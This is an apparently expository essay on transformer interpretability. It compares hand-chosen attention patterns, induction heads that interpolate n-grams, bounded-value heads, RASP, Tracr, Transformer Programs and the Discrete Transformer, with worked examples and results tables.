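Long matches are reliable but rare, so a head that requires them often has nothing to attend to. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that learned induction heads can avoid this problem. They hand-wrote the weights of a two-layer model. In the first layer, each of $k$ heads reads from a different fixed distance back, from 1 to $k$ tokens. The second-layer head compares the last $k$ tokens with every earlier stretch of the same length and gives more weight to stretches that agree in more positions, multiplying the weight by a constant, $e^{\beta}$, for each agreement.

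In the same eight letters, with $k=2$ and $\beta=2$, "c" follows a full match, so it gets a weight of $e^4\approx 54.6$. "d" follows a stretch that agrees only in its last letter, so it gets $e^2\approx 7.4$. The other four candidates get 1 each. After dividing by the total, the model predicts "c" with a probability of 83% and "d" with 11%. With a much larger $\beta$, it would predict "c" with near certainty, as the exact rule for two tokens does.

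A marker at the start of the text is another safeguard. If the head always gives the marker a constant weight, and the marker stands for an even guess over the vocabulary, the prediction stays closer to even until the text has supplied enough matches. With a weight of 7.4 on the marker and a vocabulary of the five letters in the example, the probability of "c" falls from 83% to 76%. Statisticians used both devices in language models long before transformers, to avoid relying too much on a few examples. D'Angelo and colleagues found that transformers trained on sequences from random processes developed the attention patterns their construction predicts.

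The hand-written heads of Akyürek and colleagues give equal weight to every exact match and none to partial ones. Stacking heads that match one, two and three tokens restores some flexibility, because the model can use a short match when there is no long one. That may be why the mixed stack reduced GLA's perplexity almost four times as much as six layers that matched a single token.

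## Does a known pattern mean a known function?

The rule for an n-gram head almost describes its job, which is to find what followed earlier copies of the last few tokens. Most hand-chosen rules are less informative. Knowing that a head reads from the previous token doesn't tell you what it does with the information there. The rule only makes it certain where the head can't read from, although Li and colleagues argue that models with their four patterns are more interpretable than ordinary ones because we know "with certainty the information encoded" in each patterned head.

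### The argument from three criteria

Li and colleagues base their claim on a framework from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) for judging interpretations by three criteria.

- Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Li and colleagues point to their higher scores, which varied little between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.03 ROUGE points).
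- Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures the relationships that the model has learned. Li and colleagues argue that their patterns raise it by writing useful relationships between tokens directly into the attention weights.
- Relevancy is whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. Li and colleagues argue that their patterns are relevant because people found them and then checked that they matter for the task.

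The first point holds for most of their models, but not for the one that lost accuracy on Wiki-727K when every head followed a pattern. The gains are unusual, since Murdoch and colleagues expect that constraining a model to make it readable will often lower its accuracy.

The second point is weaker because Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy in terms of what a model has learned, and the model did not learn a patterned head's rule. A description of the rule leaves out what the model did learn, which is in the value path and, for masked heads, in the weights on the permitted tokens.

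Murdoch and colleagues give a linear model with few non-zero coefficients as an example of a readable model. If such a model predicts house prices and the coefficient for door colour is zero, door colour has no effect on the prediction. A zero in an attention matrix is a much weaker constraint, because it only stops one head in one layer from moving information from one token to another. The same information may still arrive through another head, or through a third token in a later layer.

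Li and colleagues did not test relevancy, meaning whether the patterns help anyone, such as an editor who wants to know why the summarizer skipped a sentence. They leave user studies to future work. Elsewhere they make the more modest claim that the patterns give insight into "a subset of parameters in the model", which is easier to defend.

### What a mask guarantees

If a rule forbids token $i$ to read from token $j$, the weight $A_{ij}$ is exactly 0. Changing the vector of token $j$ then has no effect on what the head adds to token $i$. The weights on the permitted tokens don't change either, because the softmax is computed over those tokens alone. This follows from the rule itself, so it holds however the head is trained and doesn't need experimental confirmation.

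The guarantee applies to the vectors, but two of the four rules also depend on the words. In a matching-token head, the second "The" in "The cat sat . The dog slept ." can't read from "dog". But if you change "dog" to "The", that position becomes a match and the head can read from it.

To find out what the rules guarantee for a whole network, add up the tables of ones and zeros for all the heads in a layer. Then add the identity matrix $I$, because every token also keeps its own vector:

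$$B=I+\sum_h M^{(h)}$$

The entry $B_{ij}$ is positive if token $i$ can get information from token $j$ in one layer. The feed-forward parts don't move information between tokens, so after $L$ layers with the same rules, token $i$ can depend on token $j$ only if $(B^L)_{ij}$ is positive.

In a six-layer encoder whose only heads are previous-token and next-token heads, $B$ has ones on the diagonal and just above and below it, so $B^6$ is 0 for any two tokens more than six places apart. Each other entry of $B^6$ is the number of possible routes between the two tokens. There are 141 routes from a token's original vector to its own final vector, 50 from a token three places away, and only one from a token six places away.

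This has a practical consequence for a summarizer like BERTSum, which scores each sentence from the marker in front of it. Sentences in CNN/DM average about 22 words, but with only these heads, the marker could get information from just the first six tokens of its sentence and a few tokens before it. Rewriting the rest of the sentence could not change its score. (A program that lets the first token of the text read evenly from everything, as some do by accident, would break the guarantee near the start of the text.)

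The guarantee is much weaker for the model with all four patterns, even when every head follows one. In the eight-token example, the four heads together permit 54 of the 64 connections in one layer and all 64 after two. The main reason is the exemption for words that occur once, which lets them attend to the whole text in the first layer. In the second layer, the intra-sentence head can pass that information to the rest of the sentence. After two layers, every token in a sentence with at least one such word may therefore depend on the whole article.

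The table shows how information about "cat" can reach "slept" in the other sentence.

| Way across | Steps | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Once-only word | "slept" reads from "cat" | 1 |
| Repeated word | First "The" reads from "cat", second "The" reads from first "The", "slept" reads from second "The" | 3 |
| Over the border | First full stop reads from "cat", second "The" reads from that full stop, "slept" reads from second "The" | 3 |

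Removing the exemption would close the first route but not the others. Nearly every sentence ends in a full stop, so the matching-token heads would still connect most sentences within three layers. Steps over the border are slower. On their own, they take six layers to carry information three sentences ahead, and it reaches only the first token of that sentence.

The rules exclude few long-range relationships in the network as a whole, so this model's sparsity ratio of 0.86 does not mean that 86% of relationships between tokens are impossible. The rules do limit the routes information can take between tokens, which gives an analyst a short list of places to check.

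### What the rule leaves open

Elhage and colleagues distinguish where a head reads from what information it moves, and this distinction is the most basic objection to the claim of certainty. Two previous-token heads can have the same attention matrix and do different jobs. One might record that the previous word is an article, which helps to identify nouns, while the other might copy the previous word's identity, which an induction head needs. Elhage and colleagues also suspect that some heads that mostly read from the current token delete information by writing back the negative of what they read. A rule that each token reads from itself would therefore fit both a head that copies and a head that erases.

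In reply, one can say that the rule at least reduces the problem to a single unknown. Leaving aside layer normalisation, a fixed previous-token head computes

$$h(x)_i=W_OW_V\,x_{i-1}$$

so everything it does is in one matrix product. In the first layer, $x_{i-1}$ contains only the previous word and its position, so you could list what the head adds for every word in the vocabulary. Now take a model that consists of one such head and no feed-forward parts. After the words A and B, it scores each candidate next word by adding two numbers, one from a table for B and one from a table for A. Here a known pattern, together with the two tables, does give a known function.

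In deeper layers, knowing a head's pattern is not enough to know its function, because the vector at each position no longer represents a single word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates how much each input token contributes to each later vector, and reports strong mixing from the third layer on. In an encoder with only previous-token and next-token heads, the vector at position $i-1$ can hold information from positions $i-3$ to $i+1$ when it enters the third layer. A third-layer head that attends to the previous token may therefore pass token $i$ some of its own information.

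But the same paper also found that a position's original word generally remained the largest single contributor to its vector, and that the word could often be recovered even when the other words together contributed more. So the label "previous token" is still meaningful in upper layers, though no longer complete.

Masked heads add another unknown because they still compute their own attention weights over the tokens the mask permits. The table shows how much freedom that leaves for one token in a 512-token article.

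| Head and reading token | Permitted sources | Weights that can vary freely |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1 | 0 |
| Matching-token head, word that occurs three times | 3 | 2 |
| Intra-sentence head, sentence of 22 tokens | 22 | 21 |
| Matching-token head, word that occurs once | 512 | 511 |

When a word is repeated, it hardly matters in the first layer which occurrence a head attends to, because their vectors differ only by position. It matters in later layers, where each occurrence has picked up a different context. Inspecting the weights on a particular text means reading a learned head's attention after the fact, which choosing patterns was supposed to make unnecessary.

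### What the dispute over attention weights implies

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether a model's attention weights explain its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for weights that differed as much as possible from a model's own but left its prediction almost unchanged. For many examples they found very different weights, which they argued were equally plausible explanations.

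Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the component that computes attention weights trains together with the model's other layers, so swapping in other weights afterwards breaks the link that made the originals informative. In their view, attention weights provide an explanation, but not the only one.

Heads with hand-chosen patterns avoid some of this problem. A fixed head's weights are part of the model's definition, and the other layers trained with them in place, so replacing them would produce a different model rather than another reading of the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply therefore applies at least as strongly to fixed heads as to learned ones.

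Jain and Wallace's main finding still matters, because if very different weights can give the same output, the output may not depend much on where a head attends, and knowing where it attends would explain little. In some heads, the exact weights seem to matter little. When Li, Tai and colleagues replaced the weights of the steadiest quarter of a language model's heads with fixed averages halfway through training, perplexity rose by only 0.77%.

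Wiegreffe and Pinter also used a control that suits patterned heads. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they compared each model with one whose attention weights were fixed and uniform. They dropped the datasets on which the learned weights were not significantly better, reasoning that attention can't explain a result that doesn't need it. The equivalent test for a previous-token head would be to train the same model with a head that attends equally to every token. If that model does just as well, the pattern isn't why the original works. Li and colleagues didn't run this comparison for any of their patterns.

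Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reaches its output. People picked the four patterns partly because they made sense, so their plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness. The rule correctly describes where the head can read by construction, but a claim about the head's function, such as "this head finds the main topic of the article", needs its own evidence.

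### The same pattern can help or hinder

A head's contribution also depends on how later parts of the network use its output. A previous-token head is essential when an induction head in a later layer uses that output, but in the summarizers, positional heads on their own lowered the scores.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers with learned attention heads to judge strings of parentheses. On every training string, a rule that only requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave the same answer as a rule that requires them to nest properly. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but on new strings where the rules disagree, such as "))((", some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

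In many models, certain heads tracked violations, the points in a string where more parentheses have closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. But these heads were of two kinds with opposite effects:

- One kind always attended more to the violations. When the researchers forced every head in models with this kind to attend evenly to all earlier tokens, the models followed the nesting rule less often.
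- The other kind attended to violations or to the remaining tokens, depending on how the string ended. The same intervention made models with this kind follow the nesting rule more often.

Both kinds of head track the same structure and are a sign that a model has learned nesting. But the second kind interfered, and you could not have told that from the attention patterns.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues see this as evidence that patterns can predict a model's behavior without causing it. This predictive value doesn't carry over from learned heads to imposed ones, because a violation-tracking head shows what a model learned only if the head developed during training.

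One advantage of imposed patterns in this comparison is that they don't change with the input. A previous-token head reads from the previous token in every text. A learned head's pattern can change, and on the new strings a quarter of the second kind of head switched to favouring violations.

The function of a patterned head is also uncertain because any remaining learned heads may do much of the computation, and so may the feed-forward layers, as they seemed to in You and colleagues' translation models. Li and colleagues reply that their patterned heads have high importance scores, so the model does use them, but the scores don't show what it uses them for.

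### Constraining what a head detects

Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, works on the other half of the head. He leaves the attention pattern learned and constrains the values. In an ordinary head, a value vector is a list of numbers with no fixed scale, so a 3.7 in the tenth place means nothing on its own. Oskin passes each number through a sigmoid function $\sigma$, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

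$$V=\sigma(XW_V)$$

Here $X$ holds the tokens' vectors. Each entry in a vector, called a channel, can then serve as a score for whether the token has some feature. For example, a channel that detects words about the economy might give "taxes" 1 and "the" 0. If the head puts 75% of its attention on "taxes" and 25% on "the", the channel's output is 0.75. The sigmoid adds no parameters.

Training decides which features the channels detect. Oskin adds two small penalties to encourage readable ones:

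- The sparsity penalty adds up all the values, which pushes channels towards 0 unless they are useful.
- The crispness penalty adds up $v(1-v)$ for every value $v$. It is 0.25 for a value of 0.5 and 0 for a value of 0 or 1, so it favours clear yes-or-no answers.

A second design, the Boolean head, combines two scores, $A$ and $B$, in each value. Half the channels compute $A\times B$ ("A and B") and the other half compute $A\times(1-B)$ ("A and not B").

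Oskin counts a channel as selective if its value varies between tokens and, more than half the time, is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. The table shows results for models with 125 million parameters, trained with the sparsity penalty alone. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context.

| Heads with bounded values | Selective channels | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity |
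|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| Half, single scores | 58% | 26.5% | 110.0 |
| All, single scores | 44% | 21.4% | 189.6 |
| Half, Boolean | 60% | 27.3% | 94.4 |
| Three quarters, Boolean | 62% | 23.8% | 123.0 |
| All, Boolean | 60% | 24.7% | 129.6 |

Oskin describes quality as level with the ordinary model's, which is fair for the models with half their heads bounded. But bounding every head with single scores raised perplexity by 73%, and the increase was still 34% with both penalties. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise. With other combinations of the penalties, the selective share fell as low as 38%.

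A channel can also be selective without having a clear meaning. Oskin names a channel by looking at the words that activate it most. One responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", which he reads as abstract concepts. Another responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not", which don't suggest an obvious name. About half of the selective channels he examined had a clear meaning. If that holds in general, one could name between a fifth and a third of all channels.

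Naming a channel also doesn't fully explain what a head does, because Oskin leaves the output projection unconstrained. He first tried to make each head's output correspond directly to words, but the values stopped varying with the text, apparently because a head could lower the training error by always promoting the most common words. With an unconstrained output, a reader can learn what a head detects but still has to work out what the rest of the network does with it.

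In one failed run, Oskin trained a model with nine bounded heads and three ordinary, unconstrained ones per layer, using single scores. In two of the early layers, the outputs of the ordinary heads grew to more than 100 times the size of the bounded heads' outputs, and training broke down. He infers that the three ordinary heads had to express everything the bounded heads could not. Models with six ordinary heads or none trained normally.

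The two approaches make different parts of a head readable.

| | Hand-chosen pattern | Bounded values |
|---|---|---|
| Known before training | Where the head can't read from | Each channel is a score from 0 to 1 |
| Unknown before training | What the head carries | Where it reads and what each channel detects |
| Most readable layers | The first, before tokens mix | The deeper half, where 70–95% of channels were selective |

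In principle, one head could have both constraints. A previous-token head with bounded values would compute $W_O\,\sigma(W_Vx_{i-1})$, and each channel would indicate whether the previous token's vector has a certain feature. Neither Li and colleagues nor Oskin built such a head, but other researchers have restricted both the attention and the values, using discrete values.

### A test of whether the function is known

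Someone who knows what a head does should be able to predict what happens when they change it. They have to make the prediction before seeing the result, because almost any result can be explained afterwards.

Some predictions follow from the rules alone. In the model with only previous-token and next-token heads, replacing a word seven places away must leave a token's final vector unchanged. If the vector changes, the program has a bug. This check can show whether the mask works, but not what the head does.

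A claim about function makes riskier predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that matching-token and intra-sentence heads together raise the scores of sentences whose words recur in the article. The earlier mechanism, in which the model uses sentence markers to compare sentences, would let it lower the scores of sentences that repeat one another. Suppose an article has two sentences that make the same point, and one is replaced with an unrelated sentence of equal length. The remaining sentence should score lower on Li and colleagues' account, because its words now recur less often, but higher on the marker account, because it no longer has a duplicate. The attention rules are the same on both accounts, so knowing them doesn't show which prediction is right.

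Removing heads is another common test, but it is easy to get wrong. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested it on GPT-2 with a copying task. The model saw four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang identified three requirements:

1. Remove the right thing. A natural way to switch off one of GPT-2's twelve heads is to set a twelfth of the attention part's output to zero. By that point, however, the output projection has already mixed all the heads. Compared with removing the head before the projection, this method gave almost unrelated results (a correlation of 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.
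2. Use a measure with room to move. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems Huang used for comparison. Accuracy can't fall below 0%, and near 100% it can hide a large loss of confidence. The probability that the model gives to the correct answer still registers changes in both cases.
3. Compare with other heads on new data. Huang chose five heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one lowered the probability of the correct word by about a third on average, compared with 3% for random heads and 5% for other heads in the same layers.

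Even this did not show that the five heads are for copying, because removing them also made arithmetic worse. The extra harm to copying was not clearly larger than when random heads were removed (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang concludes that the heads matter for the task, but doesn't claim to know what they compute.

Kadem and Zheng note that if two components do the same job, removing either one has little effect. Li and colleagues' eight-head model with no learned heads has twelve copies of each pattern across its six layers, so removing one copy would probably understate what the pattern does. It makes more sense to test a pattern by changing all twelve copies at once.

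Patterned heads also allow a more precise experiment. Setting a head's output to zero creates a condition that was absent from training, and this alone may lower the model's scores. With a fixed head, a researcher can instead change only where it reads, for example by making a previous-token head read two places back, and leave the value path unchanged. The result would then depend on that change, though the later layers may still receive input unlike what they received in training.

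Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind, with the prediction made in advance, on heads with hand-chosen patterns. Li and colleagues trained models with different combinations of patterns and estimated each head's importance, but did not predict the effect of an intervention. Raganato and colleagues came closer. They disabled each fixed head across all encoder layers of their translation models and measured which heads mattered, but did not first state what each one did. Oskin's list of future work includes editing a named unit and measuring the effect on the model's behavior.

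## Can the rule be learned and still be readable?

Someone who writes a head's rule by hand has to guess which rule will help, and the positional heads in the summarizers show that the guess can be wrong. Ordinary training avoids the guess but produces heads that someone then has to decipher. A designer can combine the two by defining a class of readable rules and letting training pick one for each head. Software then prints the trained network as code. These designs also restrict what information a head moves, which a hand-chosen pattern leaves to training.

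### A language for attention rules

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, describe such a class as a small programming language called RASP. A RASP program works on lists with one entry per token. Two lists are built in: `tokens` is the text itself, and `indices` holds the positions, counted from 0. Two operations together do the work of an attention head:

- `select(keys, queries, rule)` compares every token's key with every token's query and returns a table of true and false, with one row per reading token.
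- `aggregate(table, values)` gives each token the average of the values that its row marks as true.

Three of the four patterns take one line each:

```
previous_token = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
next_token     = select(indices, indices + 1, ==)
matching_token = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
```

In the first line, a source's position must equal the reader's position minus one. In "The cat sat . The dog slept .", "slept" is at position 6, so it selects only "dog", at position 5. The intra-sentence pattern needs two steps because the program must first number the sentences by counting the full stops before each token.

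The exemption for words that occur only once also takes two steps. RASP's `selector_width` operation counts the true entries in each row. Applied to the matching-token table, it gives 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 for the eight tokens. The rule then has to let every token with a count of 1 read from every position. A transformer would need one layer to count and a later one to use the counts. The hand-written masks avoid this because ordinary software counts the words before the model runs.

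RASP gives all selected tokens equal weight, so its heads are fixed rather than masked. Weiss and colleagues checked whether ordinary transformers learn the same rules on their own. They trained models on eight small tasks, such as sorting and reversing a string, using the model size that their program for each task required. The best models reached 96% to 100% accuracy, but the learned attention fully matched the program's in only one task. On three of the harder tasks, they then added a training penalty for departing from the program's attention patterns. All three models scored above 99% and learned patterns similar to the program's.

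### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a RASP program into the weights of a decoder without any training. It gives each variable in the program its own entries in the token vectors. Each `select` becomes a head's query and key matrices, and each `aggregate` becomes its value path.

One program calculates, at each token, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". The compiled model uses 14 numbers per token. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. In this model, we know both which tokens the head attends to and what information it moves.

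Tracr is mainly for testing interpretability tools, since a researcher can compare a tool's explanation with the program the model runs. Lindner and colleagues consider passing such tests a minimum requirement for a tool, because they don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way.

They also found that a little training can make the program a wrong description of the model. They compressed the vectors of a compiled sorting model by training a single matrix and no other weights. The model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The program stores each token's target position as a row of yes-or-no entries, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

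### Letting training pick the rule

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restrict a transformer so that, whatever it learns, software can convert it into an equivalent Python program. During training, a head in such a Transformer Program learns which named variable to use for each of its query, key and value. It also learns a predicate, which is a table that assigns exactly one key value to every query value.

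Each token then reads from the nearest token with a matching key, or from the first token of the text if no key matches. The head copies the chosen variable and stores it under a new name so that later heads can use it. A second kind of head counts the matching tokens. The feed-forward parts are lookup tables with two inputs.

Training works by small adjustments, which yes-or-no choices don't allow. The model therefore starts with mixtures of the options and sharpens them gradually by lowering a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. If two options have scores of 2 and 1, the better one gets 58% of the weight at the starting temperature of 3, and practically 100% at the final temperature of 0.01. (This leaves out the random noise that training adds to the scores.)

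In the simplest test, the model reads alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and must give the number that followed the final letter's earlier appearance, here 1. A model with two heads learned to do this perfectly, using the same two steps as an induction head, although nobody had programmed them in.

### How well Transformer Programs work

Friedman and colleagues scored their programs on seven of the small RASP tasks by the share of correct output tokens. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs on a wider range of model sizes, added arithmetic, and also counted how often the complete answer was correct.

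| Task | Tokens correct, 2023 | Tokens correct, 2026 | Whole answers correct, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each token's occurrences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.09% | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.69% | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add numbers of one or two digits | – | 75.12% | 2.73% |

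The last two rows show how much token accuracy can overstate performance. The addition program gets three quarters of the tokens right but almost none of the sums.

Friedman and colleagues also tried five language tasks, with texts of at most 64 words. The baseline for labelling named entities (names of people, places and organisations) gives each word its most common label. The baseline for the other tasks ignores word order.

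| Task | Word statistics | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question types (accuracy) | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective (accuracy) | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| News topics (accuracy) | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

In classifying film reviews and subjectivity, the program beats simple word statistics by less than half a point, so its attention rules contribute almost nothing. The rules do matter for named entity recognition, where the program also beats the standard transformer by 5.6 points. That task has only about 14,000 training sentences, so the restrictions may help because data is scarce, as in translation.

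The named-entity program contains a previous-token head whose function is readable. It copies one feature of the previous word, and if that feature has a value shared by "at" and "In", the current word is more likely to be a place.

### Where they fall short

Standard transformers did better on most of the small tasks. When Friedman and colleagues doubled the sequence length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

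One reason to expect trouble with longer texts is that a Transformer Program learns "read the previous token" as a list of separate entries: position 3 reads position 2, position 4 reads position 3, and so on. The list has no entries for positions beyond those in training, whereas the hand-written rule $j=i-1$ covers every length.

Training also has trouble finding good rules. Friedman and colleagues knew a correct program for reversing strings of up to 16 tokens, but models trained from random starting points scored only about 24%. They then set the heads' predicates by hand, along with the variables that the heads and the feed-forward part read, and trained the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two of three runs and 80.8% in the third. When they also trained the second head's predicate, accuracy fell to 40% or less, but when they instead trained the feed-forward part's choice of inputs, it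 was still about 95%. In this case, the hard part was learning where to attend, which hand-chosen patterns remove from training.

Sharpening the choices can also make a good solution much worse. In one of Lee and colleagues' addition runs, the model got 90.5% of the sums right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted at that point got 14.16% right. After further training towards discrete choices, the model's final accuracy was 56.12%.

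### Is the code readable?

The learned programs are often long. After automatic shortening, the best ones from 2023 ran from 160 to 892 lines. By comparison, a person can write a RASP program that sorts distinct numbers in four lines. One learned sorting program relies partly on rules of thumb. For example, one of its heads attends to a 1 when filling the first places of the answer and to a 4 when filling later ones.

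Readable code can still reveal faults that tests miss. One of Lee and colleagues' counting programs had a perfect test score, but given seven copies of the number 4, it output 6. The code showed that it had counted seven correctly but had no label for "7", because 7 was never the answer in a training example. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained models gave the correct answer for all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens. This exhaustive test proves what the whole model does on those inputs, which no experiment with hand-chosen patterns does.

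Their program for ranking tokens by frequency shows the limits of knowing what each head does. The correct ranking for "1 3 4 3 4 4 4" is 4, 3, 1, but the program returned 4, 4, 1. One head correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the scores for second place would have been 15.89 for "3" and 15.80 for "4", so "3" would have correctly ranked second. But the output weights turned the count into a penalty of 8.58 for "3" and only 1.45 for "4", which put "4" second.

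The head's rule and the information it carried were both known and correct, and the error arose afterwards. The program has 96 heads and feed-forward parts and over 2,000 lines. Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but not the whole ranking method.

### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs. Each token in their Discrete Transformer carries a list of separate numbers instead of one vector with mixed contents. A head picks one number as its query and one as its key, computes attention scores, and copies a number unchanged from the chosen position. Small feed-forward parts with two inputs each do all the arithmetic. Training lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1, by which point each head attends to a single position.

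The rule isn't directly visible in the weights, because a head still calculates its scores from queries, keys and learned preferences for certain distances. Zhang and colleagues therefore look at where each trained head points and test two hypotheses:

- Fixed offset: the head almost always reads from the same distance back.
- Windowed extreme: the head reads from the largest or smallest value among the last few tokens.

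For the feed-forward parts, software searches for a formula that matches their inputs and outputs. Another program then joins the pieces into code. The code below, with variables renamed, checks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1.

```
a = previous number               # head 1, fixed offset 1
b = previous number               # head 2, fixed offset 1
m = 3.57 * (a - 0.41) * (now - 0.41) - 0.61
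answer = -0.56*m + 0.17*now + 0.07*a + 0.10*b
```

If the current bit $x_t$ is 1 and the previous bit $x_{t-1}$ is 0, $m$ is −1.47 and the answer is 0.995, which rounds to 1. If both are 1, $m$ is 0.63 and the answer is −0.01, which rounds to 0. The program simplifies algebraically to $y_t=x_t+x_{t-1}-2x_tx_{t-1}$. Both heads had learned the same previous-token rule, so one was redundant.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. The four exceptions were adding binary numbers (0.99 accuracy), checking brackets (0.98), a division task (0.67) and a physics task about magnetism (0.02). On five tasks with decimals, which MIPS can't handle, the typical error was below 0.01. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search can't express,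 so the benchmark favours the Discrete Transformer.

The designer can also influence which rule the model learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the model normally uses a head to fetch the previous number and a feed-forward part to compare the two. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward parts, a head learned to point directly at the larger number.

Some heads matched neither hypothesis, and in these tasks their output had no effect on the answer. But the two tests don't cover every useful rule. For a task that required looking up a value by its key, Zhang and colleagues had to add a test for equality, which is close to the matching-token pattern.

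### Reading ordinary transformers as programs

Restricting the model may not always be necessary. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small ordinary transformers, rewrote each one as a program in a variant of RASP, and deleted every line that the model's answers didn't depend on. One model's program for finding the most frequent letter in a string shrank from about 16 million lines to three. The program for copying a string without repeated letters reduced to an induction head made from the previous-token and matching rules.

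Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it gives the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. They found successful programs only for models that also worked on strings longer than those in training. These programs covered all eight algorithmic tasks that had such models and 9 of 14 formal languages. A model may therefore be readable because it has learned a general method, and restricting its parts doesn't guarantee that it will learn one.

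Hayes and colleagues work with full language models, but their programs only describe which tokens the heads attend to. Replacing a quarter of a model's heads with these programs raised perplexity by 16% in the best case.

### Compared with hand-chosen patterns

| Approach | Who chooses the rule | What a head carries | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen pattern | A person, before training | Whatever training makes useful | News summaries, translation with millions of sentences |
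| Tracr | A person, as part of a complete program | Known | Sorting, checking brackets |
| Transformer Program | Training, from one-to-one tables | An exact copy or count of a named variable | Texts of up to 64 words |
| Discrete Transformer | Training, and a person lists the patterns to test for | An exact copy of one number | Sequences of ten numbers |

The main gain is in the third column. The code of a Transformer Program shows which variable a head copies, whereas a hand-chosen pattern doesn't specify what the head does with what it reads. Bounded-value heads fall in between. In the deeper layers of a Transformer Program, though, the copied variable may itself be the output of another head, and a reader has to trace it back through the code.

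Models that are readable throughout are hard to scale. Hand-chosen patterns work in larger systems, such as language models with built-in n-gram heads and 340 million parameters, because they fix only a small part of the model and leave the rest to ordinary training. A fully readable model has to consist entirely of rules, and Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a good translation system in RASP, or in any other programming language. Rules can be learned instead of written by hand, but the ranking program, which took over 2,000 lines to handle at most seven numbers, was already too complicated for its makers to explain in full.
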